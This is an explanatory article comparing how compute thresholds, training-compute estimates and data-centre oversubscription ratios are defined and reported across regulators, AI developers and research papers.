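# Consistency of compute measures across organisations and jurisdictions: oversubscription ratios, training-compute thresholds and effective compute

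## What do measures of AI computing power measure?

Computing power, usually shortened to "compute", is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms. The European Union, California and South Korea consider the amount of computation used to train a model when deciding which developers have extra safety obligations. AI companies use similar figures to plan a model's training and compare it with the previous model's. Data-centre engineers use oversubscription ratios, which compare the capacity that users could demand with the capacity that a network or a set of machines can deliver at once. Many of these figures share a name or a unit but measure different things, so readers often have to convert one organisation's figure before comparing it with another's, and sometimes no conversion exists.

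Part of the trouble is that the word "compute" is ambiguous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, distinguishes two common senses. The word can mean hardware (the chips and machines that run AI systems) or the amount of calculation a task takes, such as training a particular model.

### Amounts and speeds

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent, and one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* likens compute to the number of times the beads on an abacus move. Training a large model takes so many operations that people write the total as a power of ten, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Some publications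 use a larger unit to keep the numbers short. The chart in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses the petaFLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP.

A chip also has a speed, the number of operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. The law-journal article compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speedometer reading. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount of computation. For example, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

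The abbreviations make it easy to confuse an amount of computation with a rate. Many engineers write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for operations per second, so only the case of the last letter distinguishes the two. Engine's *AI Essentials*, an explainer for policymakers, teaches this convention. In an online discussion titled *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, one commenter objected that the small "s" looks like a plural when writers use it for "per second". Heim and Koessler recommend "FLOP", without an "s", for the amount.

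Lawyers and journalists have repeatedly confused an amount of computation with a rate. In its July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gave the threshold for the most closely regulated models as 10²⁵ "floating-point operations", which is an amount. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note on the same guidelines, gives the threshold in operations "per second". One copy of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a popular reference page, contains the same error, but a later copy has the right unit. The law firm Pinsent Masons called FLOP "a measure of computing power", which could mean either an amount or a rate.

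South Korea's threshold has been reported less accurately. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree covered systems whose cumulative training computation is at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. An English version of the press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives 10²⁶ operations per second in the main text and 10²⁶ operations in the attachment. The "per second" may be a translation error. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* also give the threshold as a speed, and a footnote in the Stimson piece explains the unit as a measure of speed. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* had earlier made the same mistake about the American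 threshold, giving it as 100 septillion "calculations each second".

A machine that performed 10²⁶ FLOP/s would need a hundred billion chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, so the Korean threshold, if taken literally as a speed, would apply to nobody. The mistake is hard to spot because some rules do concern speed. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, had one reporting duty for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, as Heim and Koessler point out, another for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

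### From chips to a total

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at the same time. The manufacturer states a theoretical peak speed for each chip. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the chips ran at peak speed throughout, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In practice they fall well short of that, because they wait for data from memory or from each other, and some stand idle when equipment fails. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

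The same run uses 720,000 GPU-hours (1,000 chips for 720 hours). GPU-hours are convenient because cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and record the hours, but they leave out how much work each chip did. Converting them into FLOP therefore requires knowing which chip the developer used and its utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the same run would yield only 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On A100 chips at 40%, it would yield about 3.2 × 10²³.

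A chip's peak speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. This is commonly 32, 16 or 8, and a chip can usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. If the developer in the example switched to shorter numbers and the chips ran twice as fast at the same utilisation, the month's total would double to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same hardware, although each operation would be less precise. A plain FLOP count treats all these operations alike. According to its producers, the dataset behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* applies no multiplier for operations that might be worth more, and for some older models it counts operations on whole numbers instead of floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler use the broader term "operations" because AI training may not always rely on floating-point arithmetic.

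### How developers train a language model, and why regulators count the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with a design that determines how they combine. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, split into tokens, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or reviewing contracts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more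 likely. Pre-training has traditionally taken nearly all of the computation. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the pre-training amount. A year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training, and took this as a sign that pre-training's share may be shrinking.

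Regulators care about what a model can do, and would presumably measure that directly if they could do so early enough. But a model can't be tested before it exists, and some abilities are discovered only after release. Training compute can be estimated much sooner, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan them in detail. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross a given threshold. The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes cumulative training computation as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

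Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can exempt universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming each Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called optimistic. The estimate also depends on utilisation. At that rent, $7 million buys about 3.9 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to sustain about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of the 30-day example, the cost would be about $12.5 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the EU threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run.

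The most important argument is that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which relate training compute to "loss", the amount of error in a model's predictions, along a fairly smooth curve. For compute to indicate risk, lower loss must also bring greater capability, and greater capability must bring greater danger. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator could not have used the smooth loss curve to predict where that jump would occur.

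Another weakness is that models can improve after pre-training with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model of 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Training compute also correlates better with average performance over many tasks than with performance on any one of them. According to estimates in the law-journal article, better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so models trained with the amount of compute set by a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

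Hooker has argued on similar grounds that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Capability tests track risk more closely but come late and are harder to run, and a developer cannot know how many users a model will have before releasing it. They propose using compute as a first filter to identify which models a regulator should examine, and basing decisions about safety measures on that closer examination. This seems the most defensible use of compute. A first filter does not need to be very accurate, but its measure must mean the same thing for every model.

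### Why two figures for one model disagree

Sometimes two figures measure different quantities. The 30-day run can correctly be described by its 10²⁴ FLOP, its 720,000 GPU-hours or its cluster's peak speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Confusing these quantities can produce enormous errors, as with the Korean threshold, but readers can spot them from the unit if it is written properly.

Figures in the same unit can include different activities. Suppose the developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, another 2 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10²³ on running a second model to write synthetic training text. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training and report 1.0 × 10²⁴. Someone who added the reinforcement learning would report 1.2 × 10²⁴. Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count, which could bring the total to 1.5 × 10²⁴. This is probably the hardest disagreement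 for an outsider to notice, because each figure is a correct count in FLOP and they differ only because of a counting rule that the developer may not have published.

Estimates can also differ because developers use different methods. A developer can work from the hardware, as in the 30-day example, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission's guidelines allow either method. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, though the gap varied considerably. Heim and Koessler do not think the choice of method is critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 is roughly three months of growth. The difference matters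 little for studying the general trend, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. A model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method would come out at 1.1 × 10²⁵ by a method that gives results 1.4 times higher, and the EU threshold lies between the two.

### Who needs the figures to agree

Consistent compute measures matter most immediately to developers that sell in several countries. The Korean ministry's press release lists the thresholds together as 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in both California and Korea. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American firms to work out before launch whether their products fall under the Korean rules, and one of the criteria is training compute above "10²⁶ FLOPs". A developer would like to keep one record of its computation and use it everywhere, but it can do that only if the counting rules match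 or the record is detailed enough to recalculate the total under each set of rules.

Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds that pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Both proposals depend on companies counting compute the same way. If one company includes artificial training text in its count and its rival does not, the rival may fall below the threshold despite doing the same amount of work, and the regulator may suspect it of concealing compute when it has only followed a narrower rule.

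This would be harder for states checking each other's compliance with an agreement, because they cannot assume good faith and a developer will not readily show a foreign inspector its model design or training data. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies and even states could make verifiable commitments about compute, with data centre owners confirming how much hardware a customer used and for how long. Those records do not by themselves show which hours went into training a particular model, so the parties would have to agree on a counting rule that an inspector can apply from outside the developer, and on how large a discrepancy would count as a breach.

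## What is an oversubscription ratio, and why do published figures not compare?

The utilisation of a large training run depends partly on the network between the chips. Engineers often summarise a network's capacity as an oversubscription ratio, which is the traffic the connected machines could send at once divided by the traffic the network can carry. At 1:1 the network can carry everything the machines send, while at 4:1 each machine would get about a quarter of its full speed if they all tried to send at full speed at once.

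Operators accept ratios above 1:1 mainly to save money. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) estimated that the switches to connect 20,000 servers at 1:1 would cost about $37 million with the methods then in use. *Rail-only* (2023) puts the cost of a 1:1 network for 30,000 GPUs with 400 Gbit/s links at $200 million. Machines in an ordinary data centre rarely all send at full speed to distant parts of the network at once, so an operator may reasonably decide not to pay for the capacity to let them.

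### Counting the ports on a switch

A typical data-centre network forms a tree. The servers in a rack connect to a rack switch, the rack switches connect to a tier of larger switches above them, and big networks add a third tier. The simplest oversubscription ratio is the total speed of a switch's ports facing the servers (downlinks) relative to the total speed of its ports facing the core of the network (uplinks).

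A technical post by VMware, a software company, gives the example of a rack switch with 24 servers attached at 25 Gbit/s each, or 600 Gbit/s in all, and three uplinks of 100 Gbit/s each, or 300 Gbit/s in all. The oversubscription ratio is therefore 2:1. If all 24 servers send data to other racks at the same time, each gets 12.5 Gbit/s. Two servers in the same rack can still exchange data at 25 Gbit/s, because their traffic doesn't use the uplinks. For this reason, *The Saga of Oversubscriptions* (2013), a network engineer's blog post, suggests that small data centres can use much higher ratios if most of their traffic stays within the rack.

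The ratio also changes when equipment fails. If one of the three uplinks in VMware's example stopped working, the ratio would rise to 3:1 until someone repaired it. VMware notes that a network with no oversubscription in normal operation may become oversubscribed during maintenance. Published figures are presumably for a network with all its equipment working.

### One network with three correct ratios

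In a network with several tiers, each tier has its own ratio. *Resource Allocation in Disaggregated Data Centre Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the ratio at each tier separately from the "bottom-top" ratio, which is measured from the servers to the highest switches. Many publications give only one ratio.

Suppose a rack holds 16 servers, each with a 400 Gbit/s link. The servers can send 6.4 Tbit/s in total, and the rack switch has 3.2 Tbit/s of uplink capacity, so the ratio at the rack tier is 2:1. A hundred such racks form a group. Their uplinks can deliver 320 Tbit/s to the aggregation tier, which has about 46 Tbit/s of capacity to the rest of the network, so the ratio at that tier is 7:1. The group's 1,600 servers have 640 Tbit/s of link capacity, so the ratio from the servers to the rest of the network is 14:1.

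One operator might publish 2:1 for this network, another 7:1 and a third 14:1, and all three would be right. When every server sends at once, each can count on 400 Gbit/s to another server in its rack, 200 Gbit/s to other racks in its group, and about 29 Gbit/s to the rest of the network. That last figure is a minimum. If only a quarter of the servers, spread evenly over the racks, needed to reach another group, each of them would get about 114 Gbit/s.

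### Dividing by bisection bandwidth

Researchers often define the ratio for the whole network, using its bisection bandwidth. This is the amount of data that can pass each second between two equal halves of the machines, for the split that allows the least. Al-Fares and colleagues define oversubscription as the ratio of the "worst-case achievable aggregate bandwidth among the end hosts" (the servers) to the bisection bandwidth.

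Their definition, read literally, would rarely produce a high ratio, because the network itself limits the bandwidth that servers can achieve in the worst case. Their examples are clearer. At 5:1, only 20% of the servers' bandwidth is available for some traffic patterns. Typical designs of the time ran from 2.5:1 to 8:1, which left a server with 400 to 125 Mbit/s of its 1 Gbit/s link. The larger quantity in the ratio must therefore be what the servers could send on a network without bottlenecks.

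Dividing the servers' total bandwidth by the network's bisection bandwidth can overstate the oversubscription ratio by a factor of two. Suppose 1,000 servers with 100 Gbit/s links share a network that can carry all their traffic. Together they can send 100 Tbit/s, but each half contains 500 servers, which can send at most 50 Tbit/s to the other half. The network therefore needs a bisection bandwidth of only 50 Tbit/s, so the calculation gives a ratio of 2:1 even though the network has no shortage of capacity.

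This led to an error in recent drafts of a definition. Calabria (2026) submitted the first, *AI Fabric Benchmarking Terminology*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards. It defined the ratio as total server-facing bandwidth divided by bisection bandwidth and called 1:1 "non-blocking", meaning that the network can carry everything. The same table put the bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking network at half the server-facing bandwidth, which makes the ratio 2:1. A version that Calabria and colleagues submitted on 6 July 2026 still contained the contradiction. On 12 August, *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) replaced the definition with a rack switch's downlink bandwidth divided by its uplink bandwidth, and added a warning that the older ratio is 2:1 even for a non-blocking network.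 The July formula gives 4:1 for a two-tier network that is 2:1 under the August formula.

The August definition is easy to apply because it requires only adding up port speeds, but it leaves out everything above the rack switch. The 14:1 network described earlier would count as 2:1, and so would a network with the same racks and no bottleneck higher up.

### The order of the numbers

Writers also differ on whether demand or capacity comes first in the ratio. Al-Fares and colleagues write 5:1 for a network that can carry a fifth of the demand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, uses 1:7 for a network tier that can carry a seventh. *A Survey and Evaluation of Data Center Network Topologies* (2016) gives a single number, which is below 1 for networks with bottlenecks, so a worse shortage gives a smaller figure. *Network Aware Compute and Memory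 Allocation in Optically Composable Data Centres* (2022) likewise equates higher oversubscription with a lower ratio.

A reader can usually work out which way round the ratio goes, because few operators build more capacity than their machines can use, though Meta has done so.

### Published training clusters

Meta's Llama 3 report describes a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Each rack holds 16 GPUs, and 192 racks form a "pod" of 3,072 GPUs with full bisection bandwidth, so any GPU can reach any other in its pod at full speed. The cluster has eight pods, joined by aggregation switches with an oversubscription ratio of 1:7. When every GPU sends to another pod at once, each gets about 14% of its full speed.

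A ratio that high would severely slow some kinds of work. Meta limited the slowdown by arranging the training so that the GPUs exchanging the most data were in the same pod, and by using a job scheduler that takes the network's layout into account. Some traffic still had to cross between pods, because pre-training used up to 16,000 GPUs, which would fill more than five pods. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, misreports these details. It reverses the ratio to 7:1, places it at the "core layer", and describes full bandwidth between pods, although Meta has it only within them. It also says Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on all 24,000 GPUs.

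*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024), published the same year, describes how Meta builds Ethernet networks for AI training. According to a Meta post on this work (2024), too many large data flows were landing on the same links while others had room to spare. As a temporary measure, Meta doubled the rack switches' uplinks so that they could carry twice what the GPUs in the rack could send, which made them "1:2 under-subscribed". In Meta's notation, only the words "over" and "under" show that 1:7 means a seventh of the capacity needed while 1:2 means double.

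Doubled uplinks also make ratios at higher tiers ambiguous. Suppose a network has doubled uplinks and a 7:1 ratio at the aggregation tier. If the 7:1 compares the ports on the two sides of the aggregation switches, it includes the doubled links from below, so the capacity above is two sevenths of what the GPUs can send. The end-to-end ratio is then 3.5:1, and a GPU with a 400 Gbit/s link is assured 114 Gbit/s. If the 7:1 already compares the capacity above with the GPUs' own links, the end-to-end ratio is 7:1 and the same GPU is assured 57 Gbit/s.

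Meta's more recent network for 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a ratio of 1:2.8 for traffic between "AI Zones", which are groups of racks within a building, and the same ratio for traffic between buildings. The two ratios do not seem to multiply, since that would give nearly 1:8 between buildings. Going from 1:7 to 1:2.8 is probably a large improvement, but an AI Zone need not be the same size as a Llama 3 pod, and a bigger zone keeps more of the traffic away from the bottleneck. The training method again fits the network. Meta keeps each full copy of the model within one zone or building because the copy's GPUs must respond to each other quickly, and only the slower exchanges between copies use the long links.

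@Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a network at the Chinese company Alibaba that connects 15,000 GPUs in one pod with two tiers of switches instead of the conventional three. A pod in Meta's Llama 3 cluster has 3,072 GPUs, so a ratio "between pods" would apply to groups of very different sizes at the two companies. A training job on 10,000 GPUs could fit inside Alibaba's pod, where that ratio would not affect it, but at Meta it would have to span at least four pods.

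Two papers calculate the ratio from simulated or theoretical traffic. *RNG* (2026) does so for a "flat" network, which has no tiers and so no obvious set of uplinks to count. It pairs up the machines at random, has each send to its partner at full rate, and finds the fraction that gets through without congesting any link. It repeats this for 100 random pairings and takes the worst result. If every sender can use at least 1/r of its full rate, the ratio is r. The default design, for 64,000 servers, has a ratio of 3.25. *Understanding the oversubscription behaviour of DragonFly+ networks* (2026) also assumes that each machine sends to one partner, but calculates the expected ratio, an average that will generally look better than a worst case for the same network.

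| Network | Published ratio | What it refers to | Share of a machine's full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 24,000 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 1:7 | Links between pods of 3,072 GPUs | About 14% |
| Meta, Ethernet training networks (Meta) | 1:2 "under-subscribed" | Rack switch uplinks, temporarily doubled | 100%, with as much again to spare |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*) | 1:2.8 | Traffic between AI Zones or buildings | About 36% |
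| Flat network, 64,000 servers (*RNG*) | 3.25 | Worst of 100 random pairings | About 31% |
| Three-tier tree, 15,552 servers (*Understanding the oversubscription behaviour of DragonFly+ networks*) | 2:1 | Expected value over pairings | About 50% |

The last column puts the ratios on one scale, but the networks are still not comparable because the 14% applies only to traffic leaving a pod, while the 31% applies to pairs of machines anywhere in the network.

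### Networks with the same ratio can perform differently

An outsider who obtained two ratios calculated in the same way would still not know which network was faster, partly because bisection bandwidth measures the network at only one split. In a flat network, data often passes through several switches and uses capacity on each link it crosses. If the links between switches can carry 100 Tbit/s in total and the average message crosses two of them, the network can deliver at most 50 Tbit/s. If the average message crosses three, the limit is about 33 Tbit/s, however much capacity there is at the worst split.

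Researchers have therefore looked for a measure based on the traffic a network can deliver. According to *RNG*, Namyar and colleagues proved that a network's throughput is lowest when every machine sends at full rate to a single partner, under the least favourable pairing. They did not provide a way to find that pairing, so *RNG* samples 100 pairings at random and reports that the results fall in a narrow range. This suggests the true worst case may not be far off, though sampling cannot guarantee it.

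*Expander Datacenters* (2018) compared a conventional tree with an expander network, a flat design in which every switch has servers attached. At an oversubscription ratio of 1, the two performed about equally because the network was never the bottleneck. At a ratio of 4, the expander was much faster for most of the traffic patterns tested. Its layout relieved congestion at crowded racks, which in the tree had only their own uplinks. The tree did better when two racks exchanged data at full speed, since the expander has fewer short routes between any two racks. A buyer therefore could not have chosen between the designs from the ratio alone.

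Congestion also depends on how an operator places its jobs. *MonkeyTree* (2026) examines a cluster of 2,048 GPUs shared by many training jobs. At a ratio of 4:1 with an existing traffic-management scheme called Crux, the 99th-percentile slowdown was 10% with 256 GPUs per rack and 27% with 128. With smaller racks, more jobs spill over into a second rack and have to use the uplinks. MonkeyTree moves running jobs so they occupy fewer racks, and at 16:1 it stayed within 5% of a method that spreads traffic evenly over all available links. On this evidence, a well-managed cluster at 16:1 can lose less time to congestion than a badly managed one at 4:1.

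Some designs have no meaningful ratio for the whole network. The rail-only network omits the top tier of switches and connects only the sets of GPUs that exchange a lot of data during training, which its designers say cuts network costs by 38% to 76%. The capacity between unconnected sets is zero, so the ratio would be infinite, but the designers left out only links that language-model training hardly needs.

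### Processors, memory, power and shared GPUs

Outside networking, "oversubscription" usually means selling or installing more of something than the operator could supply if everyone used their full share. For example, cloud companies rent out virtual machines with virtual processors. If a company has sold 100 virtual processors on a server with 40 physical processor cores, the ratio is 2.5:1. The company is relying on its customers not all being busy at once. If each virtual processor is busy 20% of the time and the customers act independently, about 20 cores are busy on average, and demand exceeds 40 cores about one millionth of the time. If the customers all become busy at nine in the morning, the same ratio will leave many of them waiting.

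Companies can count processors differently because many processor cores can run two streams of instructions at once. A company that sells one virtual processor per stream can describe its server as 1:1 if it counts streams, or 2:1 if it counts cores.

A 2:1 oversubscription ratio is riskier for memory than for processors. A core can switch between customers many times a second, but stored data has to stay somewhere, so when customers fill more memory than the machine has, the operator must move some of the data to slower storage or stop a program. *Coach* (2025) uses regular patterns in demand over time to oversubscribe all of a cloud platform's resources together.

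Operators also share single GPUs among customers. If four customers take turns on one chip, the operator might call that 4:1. If it instead divides the chip into four fixed parts and sells one to each customer, the ratio is 1:1, because it has sold no more than the chip can provide. Taking turns can also distort counts of GPU-hours. If four customers share a chip this way for an hour and each is billed for an hour of GPU time, adding up the bills gives four GPU-hours, although the chip worked for only one.

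Electrical power matters most to AI companies because it often limits how many chips a site can hold. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) describes power oversubscription as adding devices to a fixed power budget on the assumption that they will rarely exceed it together. For example, a data hall with a 1-megawatt supply can power 100 servers at their maximum rating of 10 kilowatts each. If each server normally draws 7 kilowatts, the operator might install 130, which would normally draw 910 kilowatts in total.

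This hall has a ratio of 1.3:1 by the servers' maximum ratings. But if the operator has never measured a server drawing more than 8.5 kilowatts, it could claim 1.1:1. And if it caps each server's power at 7.5 kilowatts, the 130 servers cannot exceed 975 kilowatts, and by that measure the hall is not oversubscribed. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) treats the cap as the figure that planners use.

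Statements about improvement are equally hard to interpret. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's cloud could double its power oversubscription by predicting how busy virtual machines would be and which ones could tolerate a slowdown. An operator that goes from 5% more servers than the power ratings allow to 10% more has doubled its oversubscription, but its ratio has risen only from 1.05:1 to 1.10:1.

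The assumption that machines will not all peak together holds much better for inference (running a finished model for its users) than for training. The study behind POLCA, a system for managing power in language-model clusters, found that training can strain a data centre's power supply, while inference leaves more flexibility, according to *LLM Inference Serving* (2024). *Lit Silicon* (2025) also reports that training leaves less room for power oversubscription, because it uses nearly all the power provided. The safe ratio also depends on how fast the operator can cut consumption in an emergency. POLCA's designers allowed 40 seconds for a power cap to take effect, and newer Nvidia chips can respond far sooner, according to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*. Newer hardware may therefore make a higher ratio acceptable.

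### Why no common definition has settled

The existing standards documents do not define an oversubscription ratio. *Data Center Benchmarking Terminology* (Avramov and Rapp, 2017), published by the IETF as RFC 8238, defines latency, jitter, line rate, buffering and other properties of network switches. It is informational, so nobody has to follow it, and it concerns tests on individual devices, while an oversubscription ratio depends on how an operator connects many of them. Its companion, *Data Center Benchmarking Methodology* (2017), uses "oversubscription" to mean the extra traffic, about 1%, that an engineer sends to a port already receiving as much as it can handle, in order to test the switch's memory.

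The 2026 draft by Calabria and colleagues defines the ratio, but anyone may submit an IETF draft, and this one has no formal standing and expires in February 2027 unless renewed. The definition changed between July and August, which shows how little agreement there was on it. The draft gives 1:1 as the target for training networks and suggests that 2:1 or 4:1 may be acceptable for inference. Meta trained Llama 3 across a tier at 7:1, so the draft's guidance does not match what a leading developer has built.

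Technical obstacles explain part of this. A ratio for the whole network requires an assumption about traffic, and Avramov and Rapp note that traffic in data centres is uneven and constantly changing. AI has widened the differences. The Alibaba abstract contrasts ordinary cloud computing, which generates millions of small flows, with language-model training, in which each server sends a few enormous bursts at regular intervals. For processors and power, the meaning of a ratio depends on how likely customers are to reach peak demand at the same time, which the operator estimates from its own records. The operator could not easily disclose that estimate without revealing how its customers behave.

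I would not put all the weight on technical difficulty, though.

Data-centre operators did settle on a standard measure of energy overhead, power usage effectiveness, although it too depends on weather and workload. Lack of demand is probably a more important reason why there is no common oversubscription ratio. Engineers mostly use the ratio when designing one particular network, where everyone involved knows which links it refers to. Customers who compare networks care more about how quickly their work finishes. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), the draft's companion, accordingly treats job completion time as a central measure. Operators also have commercial reasons to keep their designs confidential, and they can publish a single favourable number without revealing much to competitors.

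A company could make its network easier to compare with others by publishing the speed of each machine's link, the number of machines in each group, and the total capacity between groups at every tier. Anyone could then calculate the rack, aggregation and end-to-end ratios, or simulate any traffic pattern. No law has required this. US Executive Order 14110 defined a computing cluster using a minimum network speed of 100 Gbit/s, but no oversubscription ratio.

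## How do laws define a computing cluster or a controlled chip?

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and total computing power to the US government. The definition in the Federal Register (2023), which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own, covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", transitively connected by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

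The drafters probably chose 10²⁰ operations per second to go with the order's other threshold, 10²⁶ operations for training a model. A cluster with that capacity could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation, so officials could have learned from the reports who could train such a model in a reasonable time. The definition literally covers only clusters with a capacity of exactly 10²⁰, because the drafters left out "at least". A court would presumably have supplied the missing words, but the definition's other gaps are harder to fill.

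### Which machines belong to one cluster?

"Transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast enough connections joins them, even without a direct link. The order did not specify how to measure the 100 Gbit/s. The figure most naturally refers to the speed of individual links, since manufacturers sell network equipment by link speed. But in an oversubscribed network, a machine with a fast link may be guaranteed much less bandwidth than its link speed.

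Suppose a company builds 40 pods of 3,072 GPUs, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, and connects them at Meta's oversubscription ratio of 1:7. Each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s link, and each server holds eight GPUs. If clusters are defined by link speed, all 123,000 GPUs form one cluster. Each GPU is assured only 57 Gbit/s to other pods, however, so if clusters are defined by assured bandwidth, each pod is a separate cluster with about 3% of the capacity that triggers a report. But the order refers to "machines", and if a machine is a server, its eight links together are assured 457 Gbit/s, so the pods form one cluster under this definition too.

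The site condition is also unclear. A "single datacenter" could mean a building, a campus or the part of a building that one company rents. Meta's multi-building network for 100,000 GPUs might therefore count as one cluster or several. A company could put 60,000 chips on each side of a road and argue that it had two data centres, although a single training run could use both.

In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, Harned points out that better methods for training across several sites could let developers avoid some of the requirements. The order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Until the department set its own criteria, this covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer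 could therefore have avoided the rule by splitting a run between two cities. Developers had a separate duty to report models above 10²⁶ operations, even if they trained them across several sites.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a threshold based on the total operations a customer uses. Cloud companies could convert the chip-hours they bill into operations, so nobody would have to decide which machines form a cluster. A customer could still divide its work between several cloud companies, which is why Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate with each other and with the government. A large run would also become visible only as its chip-hours accumulated, whereas a cluster can be reported before anyone trains on it.

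### The peak speed of an H100

The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a numerical precision. Nvidia's datasheet lists several peak speeds for the H100, so the number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on which speed an operator uses. The figures below are for the SXM version, which is common in large clusters.

| Number format | Peak operations per second, per chip | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
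|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 trillion | About 1.5 million |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 trillion | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | About 25,300 |

"Sparsity" is a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. If two out of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip finishes the block in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as though the chip had performed them. A "dense" figure counts only the operations the chip performs. Developers rarely train large models with sparsity. Nvidia's datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. Someone who misses the footnote will calculate that half as many chips are enough to reach a given speed.

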